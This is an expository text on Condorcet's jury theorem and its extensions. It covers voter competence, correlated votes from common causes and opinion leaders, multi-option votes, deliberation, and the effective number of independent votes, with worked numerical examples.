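Adding members can make a group's verdict less reliable if they take time or money away from the existing ones. *More, better or different?* considers a fixed budget of working time that one person can use alone or several can share. Suppose someone who studies a question for *t* weeks reaches a competence of ½ + *t*/10. With a budget of three weeks, one person reaches 0.8. Three people with a week each reach only 0.6, and their majority is right with probability 0.648. To match the single person, each would have to reach about 0.713 in their week, which means learning more than twice as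 fast. Perhaps they could if they divided up the reading and shared what they found, but then the gain would come from working together and not from the vote.

If learning proceeds at a constant rate, dividing a fixed amount of study time among *n* people cuts each person's advantage over a coin to 1/*n*. A majority vote multiplies a small advantage by only about 0.8 × √*n*, so larger committees do worse. But people usually learn more on their first day with a file than on their tenth. When advantages are small, splitting the time among many people makes the verdict more reliable if each person's advantage grows more slowly than the square root of the time spent. That may well be true of a hiring panel that reads short applications, but it probably isn't true of a panel that has to master a technical report.

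### When nobody knows who is competent

All of this assumes that someone knows how competent each voter is. Feld and Grofman note that often nobody does, and that weighting votes is often impractical. Shapley and Grofman suggest having members rate one another and combining the ratings step by step into a single estimate for each person. But such ratings measure perceived competence, and a confident speaker or a senior colleague could score well without being right more often.

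Giving votes the wrong weights can make a committee less reliable. Suppose a committee of five defers to one member it believes is right with probability 0.9, when all five are really at 0.6. Its reliability is 0.6, but would have been 0.683 with equal votes. If the member really is at 0.9 and the others at 0.6, deference gives 0.9 and equal votes give 0.786. If the committee thinks these two possibilities equally likely, it should treat the member as being at 0.75, the average of the two. The member's vote is then worth about 2.7 votes at 0.6, so the other four can overrule the member only if they all agree. This rule is right about 76% of the time, against 75% for complete deference and 73% for equal votes. Doubt about someone's expertise is a reason to reduce that person's weight, but seldom a reason to ignore the expertise.

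Majority voting also looks better for the judge's panel if the group can't identify the judge. The three members have an average competence of 0.7, so a member picked at random is right 70% of the time, while the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Feld and Grofman prove that a majority is never less reliable than its average member if each member is right at least half the time. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) also compares the majority with a randomly selected juror, and extends the comparison to a randomly selected part of the group. So a group that can't pick out its best members is usually right to let everyone vote, even if a better-informed observer would have chosen one of them.

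This matters for arguments about who should have the vote. Paroush takes his result to justify some limits on participation, and mentions that democracies already exclude children. He also thinks it bears on whether students should sit on academic committees. Others have gone further and defended epistocracy, or rule by the competent. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge political questions better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people denied the vote could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A university degree, for example, is only a proxy for political judgment, and excluding people without one might make the electorate less reliable.

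The epistemic half of this reply is strong only where we know little about how competent each voter is. A hospital that has kept records of its radiologists' diagnoses for ten years knows a good deal about their competence, and would be foolish to weight their opinions equally. The reply is stronger for elections, which leave no comparable record of who was right.

### Is a competent electorate likely?

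If we can't measure voters' competence, we might still ask how likely it is to be good enough. Romaniega Sancho treats each voter's competence as a random draw and asks how probable it is that the resulting sequence of voters satisfies Berend and Paroush's condition. He proves that the probability is zero if the draws are independent and come from a distribution with a mean of one half, which favours neither competence nor incompetence. An even spread between 0 and 1 is one such distribution.

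The proof uses the central limit theorem again. When *n* competences come from such a distribution, their average differs from one half by something on the order of 1/√*n*. Multiplied by √*n*, this difference keeps fluctuating around zero, but the condition requires it to grow without limit. Romaniega Sancho takes this to mean that, without evidence about the voters, we should expect the theorem's conclusion to fail.

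The probability of zero applies only to reliability approaching 1, and a majority can be useful with a reliability well below that. If voters' probabilities of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about two thirds of very large electorates would have a majority reliability between 0.24 and 0.76. An observer who knows only this distribution would give the majority a probability of exactly one half of being right, the same as for a single voter.

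The result also depends heavily on the distribution of competence. If its mean is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one instead of zero. If the mean is 0.499, the majority of a large enough electorate is almost certain to be wrong. If all voters share a single competence, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the conclusion holds with probability one half. Romaniega Sancho, who calls the theorem a "double-edged sword", derives all these results himself.

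Drawing each voter's competence independently from a distribution with a mean of one half is a strange way to represent ignorance, because it implies that we know the average competence of a huge electorate is almost exactly one half. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would be unsure of that average, especially since voters share schools and newspapers, which tend to raise or lower their competence together. For that person, the probability that the theorem's conclusion holds is roughly the probability that the average is above one half, which could be any figure. So the argument doesn't show that competence is improbable, but it does show that we need evidence about the voters and can't just assume that competence and incompetence will balance out.

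His own remedy is to give better voters more weight while leaving everyone at least one vote. If the weights follow competence closely enough, and at least some voters are likely to do better than chance, the probability that the weighted majority is right approaches 1, even when most voters are poor judges. The weights need not be exact, but someone still has to identify the better voters.

### More than two options

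With three or more options, a large group can be reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the option with the most votes is almost certain to be correct in a very large group if voters are independent, have the same probabilities of choosing each option, and are more likely to choose the correct option than any one of the wrong options. For example, if each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong ones with probability 0.3, the law of large numbers implies that the vote shares settle near 40%, 30% and 30%, so the correct option wins.

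A group of three voters that breaks three-way ties at random is right with probability 0.424, hardly better than a single voter. A group of a thousand is right with probability above 0.999, even though about 600 of its members vote for a wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that reliability rises steadily between these sizes, as it does with two options.

The condition is that voters must be more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, so it matters how the wrong votes are distributed. If voters choose the correct option with probability 0.4, one tempting wrong option with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.15, a large group will almost certainly choose the tempting one. These voters fail the condition even though they are right more often than someone who picks at random.

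### Regrouping the options

Suppose the three options are suspects in a theft, Adams, Brown and Clark. Adams did it, and each detective accuses Adams with probability 0.4, Brown with probability 0.3 and Clark with probability 0.3. A large group of detectives will name Adams. Now suppose the same detectives, with the same evidence, must say whether the thief was Adams or someone else. If each answers in line with the suspect they would have named, 60% say someone else, and a large group almost certainly gets the wrong answer.

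Estlund called this the disjunction problem, because "someone else" means "Brown or Clark", which is a disjunction. Whether the detectives count as better than chance depends on how we divide up the possibilities. They do better than someone guessing at random among the three suspects, who is right a third of the time. But when Adams is guilty, they do no better than someone tossing a coin between "Adams" and "someone else", who is right half the time. So to apply the theorem to a yes-or-no question, we need to know how well people answer the question in that form, as well as how good they are at the subject.

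Very specific claims make this problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel voting on whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if that is the true figure, good evidence will usually fit 2.2 and 2.4 as well, so a sensible expert will vote no. Suppose such a claim is true in 2% of cases, and that experts recognise it 20% of the time when it is true and reject it 99% of the time when it is false. Each expert is then right 97.4% of the time. A very large panel votes no in every case, so it is right 98% of the time but misses every true claim.

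Average competence can therefore be excellent while specific competence, in this example competence on the cases where the claim is true, is far below one half. Specific competence can also vary for many other reasons, including misleading evidence. Here it varies because of how the question is worded, and a different wording may help. The same panel could use its knowledge if it were asked whether temperature will rise by more than 2 degrees.

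When the options have a natural order, the panel can also vote on all of them and take the median, or middle, answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem about this method that Michael Morreau published in 2021. In a large group, the median is almost certainly correct if voters are independent, have the same probabilities of giving each answer, and have a probability of being exactly right that is greater than the difference between their probabilities of going too high and too low. Suppose 20% of experts give the right figure, 45% go one step too high and 35% go too low. The difference between the last two is 10 percentage points, which is less than 20, so the median is right, while the option with the most votes is one step too high.

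## Why do people who never confer still make the same mistakes?

Competent voters can't correct one another if they all go wrong on the same questions, and this can happen even if they never confer, because the same witness or the same training may have influenced them all. Jurors who sit in separate rooms and hand in sealed ballots cast causally independent votes, meaning that no juror's vote can affect another's. But the theorem requires the votes to be probabilistically independent, and separating the jurors doesn't guarantee that.

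### Sealed ballots in a burglary trial

Suppose a burglary trial turns on an eyewitness, who says the defendant either was or was not the burglar. Such witnesses are right 90% of the time. Each juror, for private reasons, believes the witness with probability 0.8 and otherwise votes the opposite way. A juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Suppose one juror got the verdict wrong. Either the juror disbelieved an accurate witness, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the juror believed a mistaken one, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Learning of the error therefore raises the probability that the witness was mistaken from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and lowers the probability that a second juror is right from 0.74 to about 0.62. If ten jurors all got it wrong without speaking to one another, the witness was almost certainly mistaken, and an eleventh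 juror is right with probability only 0.2.

The witness is a common cause of the votes, a factor that affects several of them at once. Shared methods can have the same effect. If all the jurors have learned to treat confidence as a sign of honesty, a confident liar will fool most of them. Even conditions unrelated to the case can correlate the votes. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, mentions the temperature of the room, and birdsong that makes judges hopeful about the defendant. If heat makes everyone judge badly, one juror's mistake is a sign that the room was hot, and so that the others probably erred too.

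Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example from economics in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012). In late 2007, as the American housing market falls, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and stops them from communicating. They all read the same published figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also share a theoretical assumption, for example that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's failure to pay) seldom move together. If the figures mislead them or the assumption is false, most of the economists will be wrong at once, and asking another hundred who read the same figures won't help.

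Common causes usually make voters right or wrong together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one correct vote makes it more likely that the shared evidence and conditions are favourable, and so that other votes are correct too. Estlund points out that different influences could cancel out exactly and leave the votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that this is possible but think it exceedingly rare, especially with many voters.

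### When every juror has the same evidence

In the classical theorem, the truth affects each vote separately, as if each juror had found a different clue at the crime scene. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that in real trials the truth affects votes only through the evidence the jurors share. Most legal systems require this, since jurors must ignore anything they learn outside the courtroom. Adding jurors therefore adds interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence.

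In their model, an ideal observer doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. Given the evidence, the jurors' votes are independent, and each juror is more likely than not to vote as the ideal observer would. That probability might be 0.95 if the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 if it is confusing.

Even the ideal observer can be wrong. Dietrich and List imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If the person has no alibi, the best interpretation of the evidence may be that they were there, and a juror who reasons perfectly will then vote to convict.

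Let *q* be the probability that the ideal observer reaches the correct verdict, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Suppose each juror agrees with the ideal observer with probability *p*, whatever the evidence, and let *M* be the majority reliability that the classical theorem gives for a jury of that size with competence *p*. In this model, *M* is only the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer. The majority is right if it agrees with an ideal observer who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong, so

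> majority reliability = *q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *M*)

As the jury grows, *M* approaches 1 and majority reliability approaches *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.6, a single juror is right with probability 0.58, a jury of 25 with probability 0.777 and a jury of 101 with probability 0.883, but no jury gets above 0.9. Adding jurors only makes the majority more likely to reach the verdict that the evidence best supports. In earlier models of dependence, such as those in which jurors copy an opinion leader, reliability usually still approached certainty, but more slowly.

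The same ceiling limits how sure we can be after the vote. Suppose we start with even odds and a jury of twelve votes unanimously to convict. At *p* = 0.6, the margin rule would give odds of about 130 to 1 that the defendant is guilty. In Dietrich and List's model the odds are only 8.4 to 1, because the twelve may all have followed the same misleading evidence. In a very large jury, a unanimous vote shows that the evidence points to guilt and nothing more, so the odds approach

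> prior odds of guilt × P(evidence points to guilt, if guilty) / P(evidence points to guilt, if innocent)

Here that is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95, no vote could justify a conviction in such a case. Dietrich and List note that even ten million jurors voting unanimously might not be enough. In a jury that large, unanimity would be no stronger evidence than a 60% vote, since we should expect 60% of jurors to side with the ideal observer.

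A large jury's reliability may settle even lower than *q*. The model assumes that ordinary jurors do better than a coin toss at interpreting every possible body of evidence, but if most of them trust a confident eyewitness whom an expert would doubt, a large jury will almost always misinterpret that testimony.

### Holding the common causes fixed

If we already know that the witness in the burglary trial was mistaken, each juror is right with probability 0.2, and learning that ten of them erred doesn't change this figure for the eleventh. When we don't know whether the witness was mistaken, the jurors' votes help us predict one another only because they are evidence about the witness.

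The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in 1956. If things that don't affect one another are correlated, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Dietrich and List illustrate this with the symptoms of flu. A patient with a sore throat is more likely to have a fever, because the patient is more likely to have flu. But among patients known to have flu, those with a sore throat are no more likely to have a fever than those without one.

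This suggests a way to repair the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that holds certain facts fixed, without specifying which. If the votes are independent given those facts, and all voters have the same competence above one half whatever the facts are, then the majority again becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches 1.

The most common choice is to hold only the correct alternative fixed. This accounts for jurors who recognise guilt more easily than innocence, but it doesn't make the burglary jurors independent. Even among innocent defendants, some face an accurate witness and others a mistaken one, so one juror's error is still a sign that others erred. To get conditional independence, we must hold fixed everything that affects more than one vote, including the evidence, the jurors' shared training and the temperature of the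 room. Only private influences then remain random, such as how well a juror slept or whether he was listening when the witness spoke.

Once the evidence is fixed, a juror's vote may have little randomness left. Dietrich points out that if all the evidence is shared and a juror responds to nothing else, the evidence determines the vote. Such a juror's competence in the case is either 0 or 1.

### Why the two assumptions conflict

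Dietrich's objection is that holding the common causes fixed makes independence plausible at the expense of competence. His argument has five steps:

1. Votes are independent only if we hold all their common causes fixed, including the shared evidence.
2. Competence then means specific competence, the probability that a voter is right in cases with exactly that evidence and those circumstances.
3. Some cases are misleading, which means that their evidence or circumstances make each voter more likely wrong than right.
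4. In those cases specific competence is below one half, so the competence assumption fails.
5. If we average over all cases instead, competence is probably above one half, but the common causes now vary from case to case and the votes are no longer independent.

The table shows how the assumptions fare as we hold more fixed.

| What we hold fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
|---|---|---|
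| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct alternative | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct alternative and all common causes | Plausible | Fails in misleading cases |

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a CCTV recording. Jurors may be right in most trials, but in this one jurors who pay attention will rarely be right.

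The conflict is easy to miss because each assumption has a good argument behind it. One might say that jurors are competent because misleading trials are the exception, and that their votes are independent because nothing else connects them once we take the evidence in this trial as given. As Dietrich observes, the argument for competence is about a wide range of trials, while the argument for independence is about a single one. The theorem needs both assumptions to hold for the same probabilities.

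In a single trial, the jurors may well be competent, but an observer usually can't tell. Suppose the evidence points so strongly to guilt that nearly every juror will vote to convict. Their competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent. To find out which, the observer would need to know whether the defendant did it, which is what the jury is there to decide. Across a range of trials, we know that the votes aren't independent. If 99 of 100 voters got an answer wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, and we should expect the remaining voter to be wrong too.

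We can hold some common causes fixed without losing competence. If a hot room lowers every juror's competence from 0.8 to 0.6, we can hold the temperature fixed and the jurors remain competent at any temperature. But other common causes, such as a mistaken witness, can push competence below one half. Letting these vary correlates the votes, while holding them fixed makes competence fail in some cases. The assumptions of independence and competence are therefore logically compatible, but they conflict in practice because real questions include misleading cases, which it would be rash to rule out for almost any question worth putting to a jury.

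Dietrich also argues that voters can't stay incompetent for long, because anyone who noticed they were wrong more often than right could reverse every judgment. This may be true of a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained. But jurors in a single misleading trial have no reason to think that this is the one in which they should reverse their votes.

### When each voter produces new evidence

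The conflict can disappear if every voter produces separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Suppose each test is more likely to be right than wrong, whether or not the virus is present, and the tests err independently. Each additional doctor then adds new evidence, and the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of doctors grows.

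But something about the patient's body might affect all the tests. Suppose one patient in fifty has an unusual blood protein that makes this kind of test give the wrong result nearly every time. The majority result of a thousand tests will then be right for only about 98% of patients, and adding a test that works differently would help more than repeating the same one. On most political questions, voters can't run new tests and have to rely on a limited set of known facts.

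Mathematicians can share a false intuition, so a large majority of them can be wrong about a conjecture even though its truth follows from logic and no evidence is missing.

### A theorem that allows for misleading cases

Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2013 theorem, in which reliability climbs towards a ceiling below 1, keeps conditional independence and replaces the competence assumption with a weaker one, which they later called "tendency to competence". This requires voters to be at least as likely to face a case in which their competence is a given amount above one half as a case in which it is the same amount below. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49. The theorem then says:

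If voters are independent given the facts, and in each case share the same specific competence, which tends to exceed one half, then majority reliability never falls as the group grows from one odd size to the next. Its limit is the probability that specific competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

We can use the earlier formula for the gain from two extra voters to prove that reliability never falls. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the product *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged and reverses the sign of 2*p* − 1. Two extra voters therefore help in a case at 0.7 exactly as much as they hurt in a case at 0.3. If cases at 0.7 are at least as common as cases at 0.3, the gains at least offset the losses, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair *p* and 1 − *p*.

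The limit follows because the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right in cases where competence is above one half, almost certainly wrong where it is below, and right half the time where it is exactly one half.

In example A, each voter has competence 0.7 in 80% of cases and 0.3 in the other 20%. In example B, each voter has competence 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the other 40%. Average competence is 0.62 in A and 0.70 in B, so a single voter is right more often in B.

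| Voters | Majority reliability in A | Majority reliability in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.698 |
| 101 | 0.800 | 0.608 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Example A satisfies the premise because a competence of 0.7 is four times as common as one of 0.3. Reliability rises towards 0.80 as the group grows, but no further, because the majority in a large group is almost always wrong in the 20% of cases where competence is 0.3. If the voters were fully independent with a competence of 0.62, a group of 101 would be right about 99% of the time.

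Example B violates the premise. A competence of 0.4 occurs in 40% of cases, so a competence of 0.6 would have to occur in at least 40% too, but it never occurs. Going from one voter to three still raises reliability, because it adds 0.6 × 0.072 = 0.043 through the easy cases and subtracts only 0.4 × 0.048 = 0.019 through the misleading ones. Going from three voters to five lowers reliability, because it adds only 0.012 and subtracts 0.014. A majority of three voters at 0.9 is already right 97% of the time, so more voters can add little in the easy cases. In the misleading cases, a majority of three voters at 0.4 is still right 35% of the time, so reliability can fall much further. With eleven voters, the majority is less reliable than a single voter.

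Dietrich and Spiekermann give a similar example, in which voters have competence 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other, more difficult half, for an average of 0.74. A small group is right about three quarters of the time, while a huge one is right only about half the time. The decline is slow, and the majority is wrong on 95% of the difficult problems only once there are roughly 6,800 voters.

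### How plausible is the new premise?

Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the premise plausible because good economists, for instance, find most problems in their field easy. But most cases in example B are easy too, and average competence there is well above one half, so neither fact is enough to establish the premise. It fails if experts are excellent at routine questions and slightly worse than a coin toss at hard ones, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

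They reply that it is artificial to let competence take only two values, and they expect the premise to hold more easily if competence can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. That may be so, but cases with competence just below one half could still be more common than cases with competence just above it. To conclude that a larger group will do better, we need to know how voters perform on hard questions. The limit doesn't depend on tendency to competence, as example B shows. It requires only conditional independence and equal competence within each case.

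An observer may also be unable to list all the common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the theorem still applies if the observer can't tell the voters apart, however many there are, and so thinks the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes doesn't depend on who cast which vote. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that the votes then behave as if the whole group shared a single competence, drawn at random, and everyone voted independently with it. If this random competence tends to exceed one half, the observer can expect a larger group to be at least as reliable as a smaller one. This extends a 1993 result by Krishna Ladha.

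Under the revised theorem, education matters more in a large electorate because size alone no longer makes the majority reliable. A huge group is only as reliable as the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be right than wrong. Raising competence from 0.7 to 0.9 in the easy cases of example A would add almost nothing to the reliability of a group of thousands. Teaching voters to judge a quarter of the misleading cases with a competence of 0.7 would raise the limit on the group's reliability from 0.80 to 0.85.

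A group may also do better if different members find different cases misleading. Suppose half the voters have one kind of training and half have another, and that in one case the first half have competence 0.4 and the second half 0.7. The average is 0.55, so a large mixed group will almost certainly be right, although a large group with only the first kind of training would almost certainly be wrong. The revised theorem requires everyone to have the same competence in each case, so it doesn't cover the mixed group, but the result for unequal voters does.

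### Does discussion help or harm?

Real juries usually confer before they vote, which looks like a mistake if majorities are reliable because their members judge independently. Grofman and Feld discussed preventing discussion among voters in a 1988 article on Rousseau, who is often read as wanting citizens to make up their minds without consulting one another. Many people would object to such a ban because they think public argument is part of what makes a democratic decision legitimate.

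The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denied that discussion has to undermine independence. He argued that voters lose their independence when they choose an option just because someone else has, but that a voter persuaded by an argument is still making a judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann agree that persuasion doesn't make one vote the cause of another. But a speech that persuades several jurors is a common cause of their votes, so the votes are still correlated. Waldron's point therefore supports conditional independence given the speech, but not the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

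Discussion can also weaken other common causes. For example, jurors who have to give reasons may rely less on a first impression they all share. In the classical theorem, the overall effect is hard to work out because discussion may raise competence while reducing independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this difficulty by treating the discussion as one of the circumstances of the case. The votes then remain conditionally independent, and the only remaining question is how the discussion affects specific competence.

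A group can become more reliable even as its votes become more alike. Suppose the voters in example A begin discussing each case, which gives them a competence of 0.8 in 85% of cases and 0.2 in the other 15%. Any two voters now agree 68% of the time, up from 58%. Yet the probability that a majority of three is right rises from 0.670 to 0.777, and its limit as the group grows rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

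Sharing evidence does not necessarily make a jury less reliable. Suppose 25 jurors each hold a separate clue that is right with probability 0.6. If each votes according to their own clue, the majority is right with probability 0.846. If they share all the clues and interpret them correctly, every juror will vote with the majority of the clues and will also be right with probability 0.846. If some clues are stronger than others, sharing can make the jury more reliable, because the jurors can weigh each clue by its strength, while a simple vote counts all the clues equally. Sharing becomes risky when the jurors interpret the evidence badly, since they may all make the same mistake.

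According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion is likely to raise competence in most groups because it gives people more to base their judgments on. The benefit should be greatest in a diverse group, whose members have more to tell one another. But members can also pass on misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

A discussion can raise members' average competence and still make a large panel less reliable. Suppose it takes a group from example A to example B, by making the members very good at the easy cases while a persuasive mistake misleads them slightly in others. Their average competence rises from 0.62 to 0.70. A panel of three or five becomes more reliable, but the reliability of a panel of eleven falls from 0.753 to 0.698, and that of a very large one from 0.80 to 0.60. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition for a helpful discussion is that it shifts the whole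 distribution of specific competence upwards. This discussion fails that condition because it raises the share of misleading cases from 20% to 40%.

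## How much is a large group worth when its votes are correlated?

When voters share sources of error, their votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. People often measure the loss by calculating how many independent votes would carry as much information. For 31 voters with a moderate correlation, that number can be as low as three. It is useful and easy to calculate, but to work out how often the majority is right, we also need to know where the correlation comes from.

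### The effective number of votes

Pairwise correlation measures how far two voters tend to be right on the same questions. If both have competence *p*, it compares the probability that both are right with *p*², the probability if they were independent:

> *r* = [P(both right) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The jurors in the burglary trial each have competence 0.74, and any two of them are both right with probability 0.58, so the correlation between their votes is about 0.17.

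To see what correlation does to a group, score each voter 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each ordered pair of different voters adds a covariance of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). There are *n* voters and *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. Adding everything up and dividing by *n*² gives

> variance of the share of correct votes = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

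Independent votes have *r* = 0, which leaves the familiar *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlated group's share of correct votes therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is

> effective number of votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, *r* stands for the average over all pairs.

At *r* = 0.3, the effective number for 31 voters is 31/10, or about 3. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here, so even a million voters have an effective number below four. Weak correlations also limit the effective number. At *r* = 0.01 the limit is 100, and a group of 101 voters has an effective number of 50.5, half its actual size.

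The effective number is a good guide when a group averages numerical estimates. Suppose 31 forecasters estimate tomorrow's temperature without bias, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their effective number is 3.1, so the typical error of their average is 1/√3.1, or 57%, of a single forecaster's. If the errors were independent, it would be only 18%.

A majority vote is different because its outcome depends only on whether the share of correct votes is above one half. That share can vary equally in two groups but fall below one half much more often in one than in the other.

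### Equal correlation, unequal reliability

If voters are independent within each case but share a competence that changes from case to case, the correlation between any two votes is the variance of that competence divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In example B, competence is 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, so its average, *p*, is 0.70 and its variance is 0.06. The correlation is therefore 0.06/0.21, or 0.286.

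In example C, competence is about 0.82 in 80% of cases and 0.21 in the other 20%. The average is again 0.70 and the variance 0.06, so the correlation is again 0.286.

| Voters | Effective number | Majority reliability in B | Majority reliability in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.724 | 0.756 |
| 11 | 2.9 | 0.698 | 0.798 |
| Limit | 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two groups have the same effective number at every size, but as they grow, one becomes less reliable than a single voter while the other keeps improving. Competence and correlation alone are therefore not enough to tell the two groups apart.

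The effective number can also make a group look much worse than it is. If voters have competence 0.95 on half of all questions and 0.55 on the other half, their votes have a correlation of 0.21, only because some questions are easier than others, and their effective number never reaches 5. Five independent voters with the same average competence, 0.75, would be right about 90% of the time. But each voter in this group is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority approaches certainty as the group grows, and with 1,001 voters it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

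### Copying a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) studied majorities whose members, such as committee members or machine components, depend on one another, in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. Their best-known model has an opinion leader. In its simplest form, the leader does not vote, and each voter copies the leader with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone. The leader and the voters all have competence *p*.

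When the leader is right, a voter is right with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. When the leader is wrong, only the voters who judge alone can be right, so the probability is (1 − *c*)*p*. A huge group can overcome the leader's mistakes only if this second figure is above one half, which means that

> *c* < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

At competence 0.6 the threshold is one sixth. If voters copy the leader less often than that, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If they copy more often, the majority in a huge group matches the leader's vote, so its reliability is only 0.6, the same as the leader's.

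This happens at a surprisingly small correlation. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translates the model into standard measures and shows that the correlation between any two followers is *c*², because the leader links two votes only when both voters copy. At the threshold of *c* = 1/6, the correlation is 1/36, or about 0.03.

| Competence | Copying threshold | Correlation at the threshold | Ceiling on the effective number |
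|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 2,601 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.082 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 5 |

If 36 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 89% of the time. A huge group of followers just above the threshold has an effective number close to 36, but its majority is right only 60% of the time, whereas the majority of a huge group just below the threshold is almost always right.

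These limits appear only in large groups. If voters who are right with probability 0.6 on their own copy the leader one time in five, they are right with probability 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.48 when the leader is wrong. Majority reliability rises from 0.60 for one voter to 0.72 for eleven, and peaks at about 0.76 with around 35. It then falls to 0.74 for 101 voters and 0.64 for 1,001. Copying might therefore go unnoticed in a committee, even though it would remove almost all the benefit of numbers in an electorate.

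The leader's competence can also differ from the voters'. Karge shows that the covariance between two followers depends only on the copying probability and the leader's competence. The threshold stays the same, because it depends on how the followers vote when the leader is wrong. Above it, a huge group is as reliable as its leader. If voters with a competence of 0.6 copy the leader one time in five, a huge group of them has a reliability of 0.9 when the leader's competence is 0.9, and 0.3 when it is 0.3. In the second case, each voter is still right 54% of the time, and the correlation between votes is only 0.034.

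Karge also restates the threshold as a limit on correlation. For two options and a leader as competent as the voters, the majority approaches certainty if *r* is below [1 − 1/(2*p*)]². This limit applies only when the correlation comes from copying a leader. Suppose instead that voters have competence 0.6 in 99% of cases and 0.4 in the remaining 1%. Their correlation is about 0.002, far below the limit of 0.028, yet the majority's reliability can never exceed 0.99. The theorem also guarantees little for groups of moderate size. In Karge's example with 100 voters and five options, voters choosing alone are 30 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any other. They copy a leader one time in ten, and the leader is right half the time. The guaranteed probability of a correct result is only 0.48.

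### Can people follow a leader and stay independent?

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that votes can remain independent when voters share a leader, and that deference can even make a group more reliable. In his example, the leader is right with probability 0.8, and each of two voters is right with probability 0.6 and sides with the leader 60% of the time. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that the other is. Estlund compares them with two voters who ignore the leader and are each right with probability 0.55, so deference in this example raises competence without correlating the votes.

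Voters must choose well when to disagree. Estlund imagines someone who votes as the *New York Times* recommends seven times out of ten. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time and the voter picks the seven occasions at random, the voter is right only 58% of the time. To meet Estlund's condition for independence, the voter's competence must be at least 0.7, perhaps because the voter can recognize the newspaper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it. Followers in the model of Boland and colleagues fail this test, because they copy at random and *c*² is zero only when *c* is.

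Estlund's example is correct, but it doesn't extend to large groups. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.625. Both are right with probability 0.325, less than the 0.391 that independence would give, so their votes have a correlation of −0.28. When the leader is wrong, the voters are always right together or wrong together. The negative correlation when the leader is right exactly offsets both the positive correlation when the leader is wrong and the effect of the leader's own mistakes.

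The negative correlation in Estlund's pattern can hold for every pair of voters only in a group of at most four. A variance is never negative, so by the formula for the share of correct votes, *r* can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1). For five voters the lowest possible value is −0.25, which isn't low enough. In a large group of similar voters, any negative correlation must be close to zero, so it can offset almost none of the leader's influence. The votes can then be independent only if the voters are about as likely to be right when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, which means they hardly defer to the leader.

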